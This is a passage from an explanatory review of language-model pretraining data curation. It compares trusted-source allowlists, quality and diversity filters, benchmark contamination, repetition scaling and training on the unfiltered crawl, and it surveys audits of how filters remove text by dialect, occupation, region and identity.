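The publishers' data made almost no difference on ten general benchmarks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.5 with the data and 42.8 without it. This difference is misleading because it comes from WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, on which the model trained without the data happened to score 5.3 points higher. Excluding WinoGrande, the averages are 41.4 with the data and 41.1 without it.

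Fan and colleagues then removed another 1,158 news publishers, and the average was still 42.6. Scores on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time didn't fall either. The team attributes this to other sites republishing news articles or reporting the same facts. Even after the first round of removals, 0.267% of documents shared a 50-word passage with pages from the *New York Times* site, down from 0.354% before.

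The model trained without the publishers' data did score lower on questions that the team wrote from *New York Times* articles, at 27.5 compared with 28.9. It was also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims that people had written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist such claims. That would be an important benefit of trusted sources, but a comparison between single training runs can't establish it.

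The evidence on medicine comes from a different setup, in which the team added some of the excluded publishers back for the last stage of training. In a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, adding medical sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. After much shorter training, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by only 0.6. Perhaps a model has to learn the basics before specialist sources help, but the effect is small and would need more runs to confirm.

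These results give limited support to either side of the argument over trusted sources. They suggest that vetted publishers matter most in specialised fields, where fewer other sites repeat what they print. But the models could do without those publishers because they could learn the same facts from other sites, which an allowlist would exclude. So although the study shows that the open web can largely replace reputable sources for general knowledge, it does not show that a model could learn as much from reputable sources alone.

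### Code and variety

Everyday knowledge is not the only thing that goes missing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared several quality filters with a method that selects pages for variety. Their method represents each page as a list of numbers that reflects its content, and gives it a leverage score:

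leverage = the sum, over all directions i, of z_i² / (σ_i² + λ)

Here a direction is roughly a theme, z_i is how strongly the page expresses it, σ_i² is how common it already is among the selected pages, and λ is a tiny constant. A page entirely about one theme scores about 4 if that theme makes up 25% of the selection, and about 100 if it makes up only 1%. The method keeps adding the highest-scoring pages, which brings in underrepresented subjects.

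The team used each method to keep 40% of the same sample from a crawl and counted the programming-related documents that remained. Selecting for variety kept 1,879, more than any quality filter tested. Random selection kept 1,003. DCLM's classifier kept 1,544, about 50% more than random selection, while two other quality filters kept 837 and 712, so quality filters do not always reduce the share of code. DCLM's classifier still kept fewer programming documents than the variety method, even though about 18% of one of its two reference sets consisted of programming questions and answers.

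Ma and colleagues then trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of the selected web text. They measured how well the models predicted code in bits per byte, where lower is better. The variety method scored 2.56, DCLM's quality filter 2.67 and random selection 2.73. But DCLM's filter did best on seven tests of language and common sense, averaging 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for the variety method and 47.7% for random selection.

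When the team replaced 30% of the web text with code, the scores improved to 0.62, 0.64 and 0.64 bits per byte, leaving only a small gap. This remedy is easy because large, well-organised collections of code already exist. No comparable collection covers how people fix a tap, coach a children's football team or live with a chronic illness, so a developer who removes that material from the crawl will find it harder to put back.

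In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers have to choose between quality and variety. They trained models with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using half of each of two corpora. They selected the text at random, by the score from FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier, by a measure of variety, or by both together. They averaged the results over ten benchmarks.

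| Selection method | From DCLM | From FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Variety only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality and variety | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Combining the two worked best on both corpora, even though the combined selection from DCLM had a lower average quality score than the quality-only one. Quality filtering's below-random score on FineWeb, the result that seems most damaging to it, comes entirely from one test, BoolQ. The quality-only model scored 49.5% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, no better than chance. On the other nine tests, it beat random selection by about one point on average. The combined method still came first on those nine, but by a smaller margin.

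### Whether the benchmarks favour curated text

Most of the evidence for curation comes from benchmarks, and many benchmarks look like exams. Filtering for textbooks and tidy answers may raise scores by training the model on text that resembles the test, without making it more useful in general. It may also select pages that contain the test questions, a problem known as contamination.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, tested whether classifiers used to filter training data favour benchmark questions. They mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into 99,965 ordinary web documents, then used four classifiers to rank them all. DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from a school mathematics test in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any such questions already in the crawl would become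 about 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them highly. The team's own classifier, trained to recognise accurate, clear and well-organised writing on any subject, did not strongly favour them.

Contamination seems to have grown as developers adopted stronger filters. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU questions in the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. Some of these matches mean little, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. But OLMo 2's training data included data from DCLM, which contains a website that had published a large part of one MMLU subject with answers and explanations.

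How much this inflates scores is less clear. OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the copied MMLU questions than on the rest, but the other models had similar gaps, including Godey and colleagues' own, at 6.2 points, and Llama 3.1, at 8.4. All the models may have seen and memorised the copied questions, or those questions may simply be easier. The researchers warn against reading the gaps as proof of leakage.

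Godey and colleagues' Gaperon models test more directly the claim that benchmarks reward the wrong thing. The team trained models of up to 24 billion parameters on text selected by its own classifier. The models scored poorly on standard benchmarks, but when another language model judged their writing, the versions with the least exam-style training tended to beat their rivals in both French and English. The researchers acknowledge that engineering choices may have lowered the benchmark scores, and a language model is an imperfect judge of prose. Still, filtering for good writing and filtering for good scores led to different models in this case.

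The objection also applies to tests that favour the open web. HellaSwag's questions come partly from WikiHow, a site of practical instructions, and partly from video captions. Instructional websites also inspired PIQA. Godey and colleagues found that models with high HellaSwag scores owed much of their lead to the WikiHow questions. A small OLMo 2 model scored 72.4% on those questions and 59.7% on the captions, while one of the Gaperon models scored 53.8% and 48.8%. The Common Pile excludes text whose licence forbids commercial use, as WikiHow's does. Some of Comma's weakness on HellaSwag may therefore reflect missing WikiHow pages rather than a general lack of common sense. But the OLMo 2 model also led by about 11 points on the captions, so familiarity with WikiHow is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

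Godey and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on benchmark test sets to see how much contamination could raise scores. Scores rose to a competitive level, and the models' writing got somewhat worse. But even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the training mixture, the models only moderately outperformed other open models. Leaked questions are far rarer in an ordinary filtered crawl, so they probably account for only part of the gains from filtering. Filtered text may also raise scores because it broadly resembles exams. This is harder to rule out, because removing copied questions doesn't change the resemblance.

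## Experiments on how the cost changes with compute

Most of the fixed-budget comparisons used few enough tokens that a filtered corpus could supply them all. A larger run uses up the filtered text, and the developer must then repeat it or add text that the filter rejected. The better option depends on how much compute the developer has, so no single filter is best at every compute budget.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* indicates how little text survives filtering. Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The first kept only pages that a classifier recognised as English. The second dropped pages that repeated themselves too much, and the third required at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" or "with". The fourth, RefinedWeb, combines these rules with similar ones, and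 the fifth, DCLM-Baseline, then removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier.

The table shows how much text each filter left and how many epochs, or full passes through that text, a training run of 10 billion tokens would take.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left | Epochs in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Common words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
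| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million | about 710 |

### What a repeated page is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what rereading adds. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. More repeats brought smaller and smaller gains, which the team described with a formula:

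D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. R\* describes how quickly repeats lose their value, and was about 15 in the experiments. At that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 are worth 10.5. However often a text is repeated, it is worth no more than 16 times its length in fresh text.

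The number of tokens in an allowlist therefore matters a great deal. However often they were repeated, Olmo 3's 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks could never be worth more than about 59 billion fresh tokens, which is 1% of that model's training run. But a list with a trillion tokens could fill the same run in about six epochs and lose only about an eighth of the value of fresh data. For a list that long, the subjects it omits would probably matter more than the repetition.

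These figures come from C4, a cleaned web corpus, and may not apply to every source. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the harm from replacing fresh text with repeats depends strongly on the domain, and is clear for Wikipedia, medical text and code. That is a problem for an allowlist built around reference works. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same decline for web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia.

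Muennighoff and colleagues also tested a filter that kept the quarter of documents that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Training on these documents, repeated about twice, improved benchmark scores, but removing duplicates did not. They advised developers who are short of text to filter only noisy datasets.

The first clear case of a filter helping with less compute but hurting with more came from models that match images with captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matched tenth. When training covered 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million, by which point the model had trained more than 30 times on each pair the filter kept, the unfiltered collection gave better results.

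The best cut-off moved in the same way. With the smallest budget, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but at 20 times that budget the order reversed. The exact budget at which this happens doesn't carry over to language models, because this kind of training compares every image with many captions, so it gets more out of each repeat.

### Training on the whole crawl

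Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked how good a model each dataset could produce if compute were no obstacle:

best loss for a dataset = the lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

They approximated this by training models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. For each dataset, they increased model size and training length until the gains levelled off or they ran out of compute. They also adjusted weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder to memorise repeated text. Otherwise, the small filtered sets would have been at an unfair disadvantage.

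The experiments applied all five filters to the 670-million-token sample. The unfiltered text produced the worst models when compute was low, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on it than on any filtered version. The best loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text, and larger models would probably have lowered it further.

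The smallest model, however, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the four looser filters' output, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs. This fits the theoretical result that a model of limited rank has to give up some patterns to learn others.

The point at which unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb also depends on the size of the sample. For the one-billion-parameter model, this crossing point came after about one epoch of the 670-million-token sample, three epochs of a 2-billion-token sample and ten epochs of a 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training to reach the crossing point. A model with 80 million parameters reached it on the smallest sample but not on the largest. The advantage of unfiltered text therefore depends on having a large model and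 a lot of compute for the amount of text available.

DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens, arguably too few to train any decent model, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still did better once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

The test text did not obviously favour the raw crawl either. The researchers averaged the loss on C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. The trend was the same on all three, which are much cleaner than the crawl and mainly in English. Much of what the English filter removed was presumably in other languages, yet large models still predicted the test text better when they had also trained on the removed pages. Results on three sets of benchmark questions were noisier but roughly agreed.

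None of these measures directly tests how well a model represents different viewpoints. A model could become better at predicting educational prose without becoming better at expressing an unpopular opinion or writing in a dialect. The result supports keeping discarded text to improve capability, but other evidence is needed to show that keeping it would improve representation.

### Adding junk on purpose

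To see how much bad text a model could tolerate, the researchers added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The second was other Common Crawl documents with their words shuffled. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as there was text in the original sample.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of junk, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled documents except the largest did better than the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The researchers expected the largest mixture to catch up, but stopped that run at 100 billion tokens. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, so a model can learn from a jumbled page containing "France" and "Paris" that the two are related.

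Random strings contain no such information but, surprisingly, adding random text equal to 20% of the sample also improved results. Larger amounts mostly left a gap that shrank with model size. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have acted as a regulariser, which makes a model less likely to memorise its training text. They also note that the strings looked a little like real writing, with words of normal length separated by spaces.

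If rejected web pages help only by interrupting the repetition of better ones, a developer with a strict allowlist could get the same benefit from a stronger regulariser instead. Jha and colleagues tested several regularisers, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. Some greatly reduced the harm from repetition, but none matched training on the same amount of fresh text. The shuffled documents also seem to have helped more than the random strings did. Regularisation therefore probably explains only part of the gain from the rejected pages.

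### Repeating better text instead

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps roughly the highest-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb. Across several orders of magnitude of compute, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline produced better models than one epoch of all of RefinedWeb.

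The result depended on adjusting weight decay. In the largest runs, models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. One epoch of DCLM-Baseline text gave a combined score of 0.550 across 22 tasks. Ten epochs of a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 when weight decay was doubled. Repetition still lowered the score, but by less than training on RefinedWeb's lower-quality text did.

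The two studies mostly answer different questions. Fang and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens and made only one pass through RefinedWeb, the larger dataset, so it never ran short. Even their most repeated set contained about 25 billion different tokens. Mohri and colleagues used far smaller datasets and trained on each for as long as it helped. Fang and colleagues expected that heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline would probably do worse than a few epochs of RefinedWeb if text were much scarcer than compute. The later experiments tested that kind of scarcity and also removed the filter entirely.

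The studies also scored models differently. Fang and colleagues used benchmarks, which may favour training text that resembles exams, while the evidence for unfiltered text comes mainly from measurements of loss. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but the benchmark results in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* make it unlikely to explain all of it.

In the closest independent test since then, Jha and colleagues trained 80-million-parameter models on the same number of tokens, using either one epoch of unfiltered crawl or 32 epochs of the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline. The models trained on unfiltered crawl performed better. But when the number of epochs was held constant, a higher share of filtered text always gave better results. They concluded that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably work better than either extreme.

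*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that relaxing a quality filter consistently worked better than repeating the top-ranked text, which amounted to only 26 million tokens in the most severe case. When the pools were the same size, the higher-quality text worked better, so the rejected text was useful mainly because the model had not already trained on it.

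By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models trained repeatedly on a small, information-dense selection of text kept a clear lead over models trained on fresh, randomly chosen text, even well beyond four epochs. The researchers expected a shortage of new text to become the limiting factor eventually. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best number of repeats changes with model size. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, their 520-million-parameter model did better with eight repeats than with sixteen. A developer who uses small models to choose a filter may therefore choose the wrong one for a large model.

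Some developers already make this compromise. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, which is few enough repeats to do little harm. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loosened the filtering rules applied before quality scoring. The usual rules would have kept 32.6% of their documents, partly because they reject pages with many symbols, such as those containing mathematical formulas. The relaxed rules kept 87.3%. Models trained on the finished corpus scored 1.8% higher on average than those trained on rival corpora, but the looser rules may explain only part of the gain because the team also changed how it scored pages and removed duplicates.

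Repetition is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many specialised parts for each token. Many developers now use these models because they are cheaper to run. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, dense models tolerated about eight epochs, while repetition began to hurt mixture-of-experts models at four and left them behind dense ones at 32. A short allowlist would therefore harm mixture-of-experts models more. Junk data might also harm them more, a possibility that Mohri and colleagues raise but did not test, since all their models were dense.

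Jha and colleagues also found that repeating academic papers, a trusted source, did much less harm when the papers were mixed with fresh web pages, especially when they made up a small part of the mixture. This did not work for code, perhaps because code has less in common with web pages. A strict allowlist rules this method out because it excludes the web pages.

### When the whole crawl might win

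The version of Common Crawl used in these studies contains 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times as many as the largest sample. To estimate when it would overtake RefinedWeb at full size, Mohri and colleagues used a standard approximation for the cost of training:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each model size, the researchers estimated how large a sample would put the crossing point at a training length of either 600 tokens per parameter or four epochs. For each of these two lengths, the sample sizes and the compute required lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending either line to 240 trillion tokens gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

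At 600 tokens per parameter, the formula implies a training run in which a model with about 17 trillion parameters is trained on the entire crawl about 40 times. With four epochs, it implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The one-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point on the largest sample at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The extrapolation therefore spans a more than billionfold increase in compute, and the good fit at small scale is weak evidence that the line stays straight.

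The paper put current frontier runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, also gives 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest run in its records, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 200-fold increase to 10²⁹ would take a little over three years. But Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 because developers cannot keep making training runs longer.

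More recent figures make the threshold look further away. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the total includes post-training. The largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, but those that used less would need more than 10,000 times as much compute to reach 10³⁰.

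Full-scale training would also differ from the experiments in ways that more compute does not fix. Duplicate pages make up a much larger share of a complete crawl than of a small random sample. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates rose from 33% to 83% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from 20 times as much of the crawl. The crawl in the experiments predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, and nobody knows whether the larger amount in newer crawls would do harm. The check for false claims covered only a few exam subjects, and a model can improve its average loss while learning some falsehoods.

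The experiments also stopped before post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. A lower loss suggests the finished assistant will be better, but these experiments did not test whether the advantage of unfiltered text lasts through post-training.

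A strict allowlist would probably become a limitation long before 10³⁰ FLOPs, the threshold for RefinedWeb, which would keep about 31 trillion tokens of the full crawl. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, one trillion allowlisted tokens could never be worth more than about 16 trillion fresh ones, however often they were repeated. A run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs already needs 16 trillion tokens under a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, and Grok 4 used about six times as much compute. A model may learn more per token from vetted text than from ordinary web text, which would delay the problem. But at that scale, a developer would probably gain more from a moderately filtered crawl than from repeating the allowlisted text again.

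## Audits of whose writing the filters remove

The case for a moderately filtered crawl rests on loss and benchmark scores, which mostly measure how well a model handles tidy, standard English. To audit whose writing a filter removes, researchers collect text whose authors or subjects they know something about, run the filter over it, and compare the share of each group's text that it discards.

Auditing a filter doesn't require training a model, so an audit can cover millions of pages with little computing. It is harder to find out who wrote those pages, because a crawl stores text and web addresses but no facts about authors. Researchers rely on clues that vary widely in reliability, such as a school's location, people's descriptions of themselves, or a program's guess at the dialect.

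### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI described for GPT-3. Its reference set had equal parts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier scores text with a probability from 0% to 100%.

To compare similar writing from different places, the team gathered 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's ZIP code and county to find census figures on wealth, education and rural population. Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Since these traits tend to occur together, the team ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

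Moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one added 6.9 percentage points to a school's average score. Raising the share of adults with degrees from 20% to 70% added about 3 points, and so did raising the median home value from $100,000 to $800,000. A school with all three advantages would therefore score about 13 points higher than a school with none. But the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's surroundings predict its score poorly.

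Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the gap between schools may therefore come from what their students choose to write about, and some may arise because such classifiers give lower scores to anything common in the crawl.

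The scores were a poor guide to accuracy and writing quality, which weakens the case for accepting this bias. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, while essays on one question, about advertising, scored more than 50 points higher than essays on any other. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

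A classifier trained on reputable sources does not necessarily pick out reliable ones. A source allowlist would do better, because its compilers could exclude unreliable outlets by name. It would probably also exclude nearly all the student newspapers, from rich and poor areas alike. The remaining sources would have their own bias. In OpenWebText, 1% of the sites supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sites are large British and American news outlets. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2018 count in which racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff.

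### Occupations, topics and regions

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) identified 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location where the page gave them. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on another page from each site.

The researchers simulated two policies for most of the filters. One kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would be kept under the first policy and about 10% removed under the second. For each of four classifiers that differ only in their reference sets, the table lists two of the occupations or roles it kept most often and two of those it removed most often.

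| Reference set | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
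| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Who scores well depends largely on the reference set. Reddit's users like games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on musicians and prizewinners. Home inspectors score badly with all four quality classifiers, probably because their pages read like advertisements. The Wikipedia classifier also removed pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" about twice as often as average. Less prestigious occupations tended to get lower scores, but the relationship was weak. Topic affected the classifiers more than most other measured traits.

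All four classifiers removed pages about homes at roughly twice the average rate. This fits the finding that models trained on the Common Pile were weak in everyday knowledge, though the Common Pile excluded such pages mainly because of its licence rules.

The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. One set of simple rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more strings that were not words. A strict allowlist would almost certainly reverse this result, since no plausible list of trusted sources would include the 2.6 million personal websites in the study.

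The English detectors had a different bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many Eastern Asian sites were product catalogues, which scored badly wherever they came from, but pages from Asia still got the lowest scores after the team controlled for topic. The detectors sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. They also gave low scores to pages that mixed English with a second language, as many bilingual people do.

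### A word list and African American English

The best-known removal filter is the blocklist Google used to make C4. Google deleted every page containing any word on the list, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed 8% of the pages, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens, because long pages have more chances to contain a forbidden word.

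Dodge and colleagues labelled each page with a dialect classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets were sent from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Among pages mentioning any of 22 kinds of identity, including race and religion, those mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The list includes the word "sex", and it removed pages such as legislative debates about same-sex marriage and medical articles.

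*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with the same classifier and found 447,032 pages of African American English before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a fall of 37%. Unlike the earlier audit, it also had three native speakers of the dialect read about 1,050 of the texts from C4.

The readers often disagreed with the classifier, especially where it was most confident. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts where it gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% where it gave at least 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages the classifier associated with Black Americans, and nobody knows the rate for pages that speakers of the dialect wrote.

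The blocklist probably still removed some real dialect. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and every feature they checked became rarer after the blocklist was applied. They also compared 12 corpora. The classifier labeled 0.18% of documents as dialect in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, and 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, it labeled 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share. The classifier's errors affect all these figures, but they seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

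Next, the team ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so including Wikipedia does not always lead a filter to score the dialect lower. However, the test used only pages that the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%. In C4, the native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such pages.

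A further test avoided this problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of recorded conversations than to tweets or hip hop lyrics, but the web contains few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. This counts in favour of curation, because a developer who builds a corpus by hand can add oral histories and recorded interviews that a crawl would largely miss.

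### Mentions of gender and nationality

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits text according to the people it mentions. The study used sentences from a 2024 web crawl to test four removal filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
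|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Word list | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT | Hate speech classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. For transgender people, its figures support this for the guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the Shutterstock word list. C4 uses the same list as its blocklist, so the result adds to the earlier evidence against that list but does not show that filters in general have this problem. The list also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

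It is also unclear what these are percentages of. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Such rates can mislead, because a filter's rate can be higher for a group even when it removes fewer sentences about that group. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 50 of them because of the word list, and 60 of 1,000 about another group, 45 of them because of the list. The list's rate among flagged sentences is then 50% for the first group and 75% for the second.

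But the paper's description can't be quite right either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to 100% or more, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3%. Whatever the true base is, 76.8% is very unlikely to be the share of all transgender mentions that the list would remove from a crawl. The same list removed only 8% of whole pages from C4, so it could hardly flag half of all ordinary sentences about cisgender people.

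The most extreme rates are for mentions of Central Americans. The word list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues do not report how many documents or websites these sentences came from. There were at least 400 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them and a single flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to a higher rate. But they could all come from a few pages, or from one advertisement repeated on many sites, and rates close to 100% suggest repetitive text of this kind. The confidence intervals for flag rates treat every sentence as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Without a count of distinct sites, the result is weak evidence about how filters treat Central Americans.

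Stranisci and colleagues also had people judge 500 of the sentences, and these annotators would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so it had relatively few that every system flagged. Those are probably the most clearly abusive, so the figure for all flagged text may well be lower.

There were only two annotators, both linguistics students working as interns. They agreed on 85% of decisions, but since both usually voted to keep a sentence, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

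κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

That is only moderate agreement. Some of the reasons for keeping text were also generous. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was kept because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Other decisions are easier to defend, such as keeping a sentence that Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic but that described how doctors examine warts.

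### Abusive and empty pages

A developer could reply that much of the removed text deserved removal, and the audits partly support this. Dodge and colleagues took a sample of the pages that C4's blocklist removed and clustered them by topic. The largely sexual clusters held 31% of the sample. They also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay". Only 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or non-sexual, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

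Text that looks like a minority dialect may also misrepresent its speakers. In a study by Deas and colleagues, readers thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts left in C4 after blocklist filtering reinforced stereotypes, and the rate was higher before filtering. But they agreed on what counted as a stereotype no more than chance would predict, so the 24.5% figure is unreliable.

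Other removed pages, such as catalogues and lists of search terms, contain little to learn from. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some writers would prefer to be left out of training data.

Comparing raw removal rates can be misleading. If a filter removed all pornography and nothing else, and pornographic sites used one group's name far more than other groups' names, an audit would find a high removal rate for that group even though the filter had made no mistakes. A fairer audit would compare removal rates among pages that people have judged harmless.

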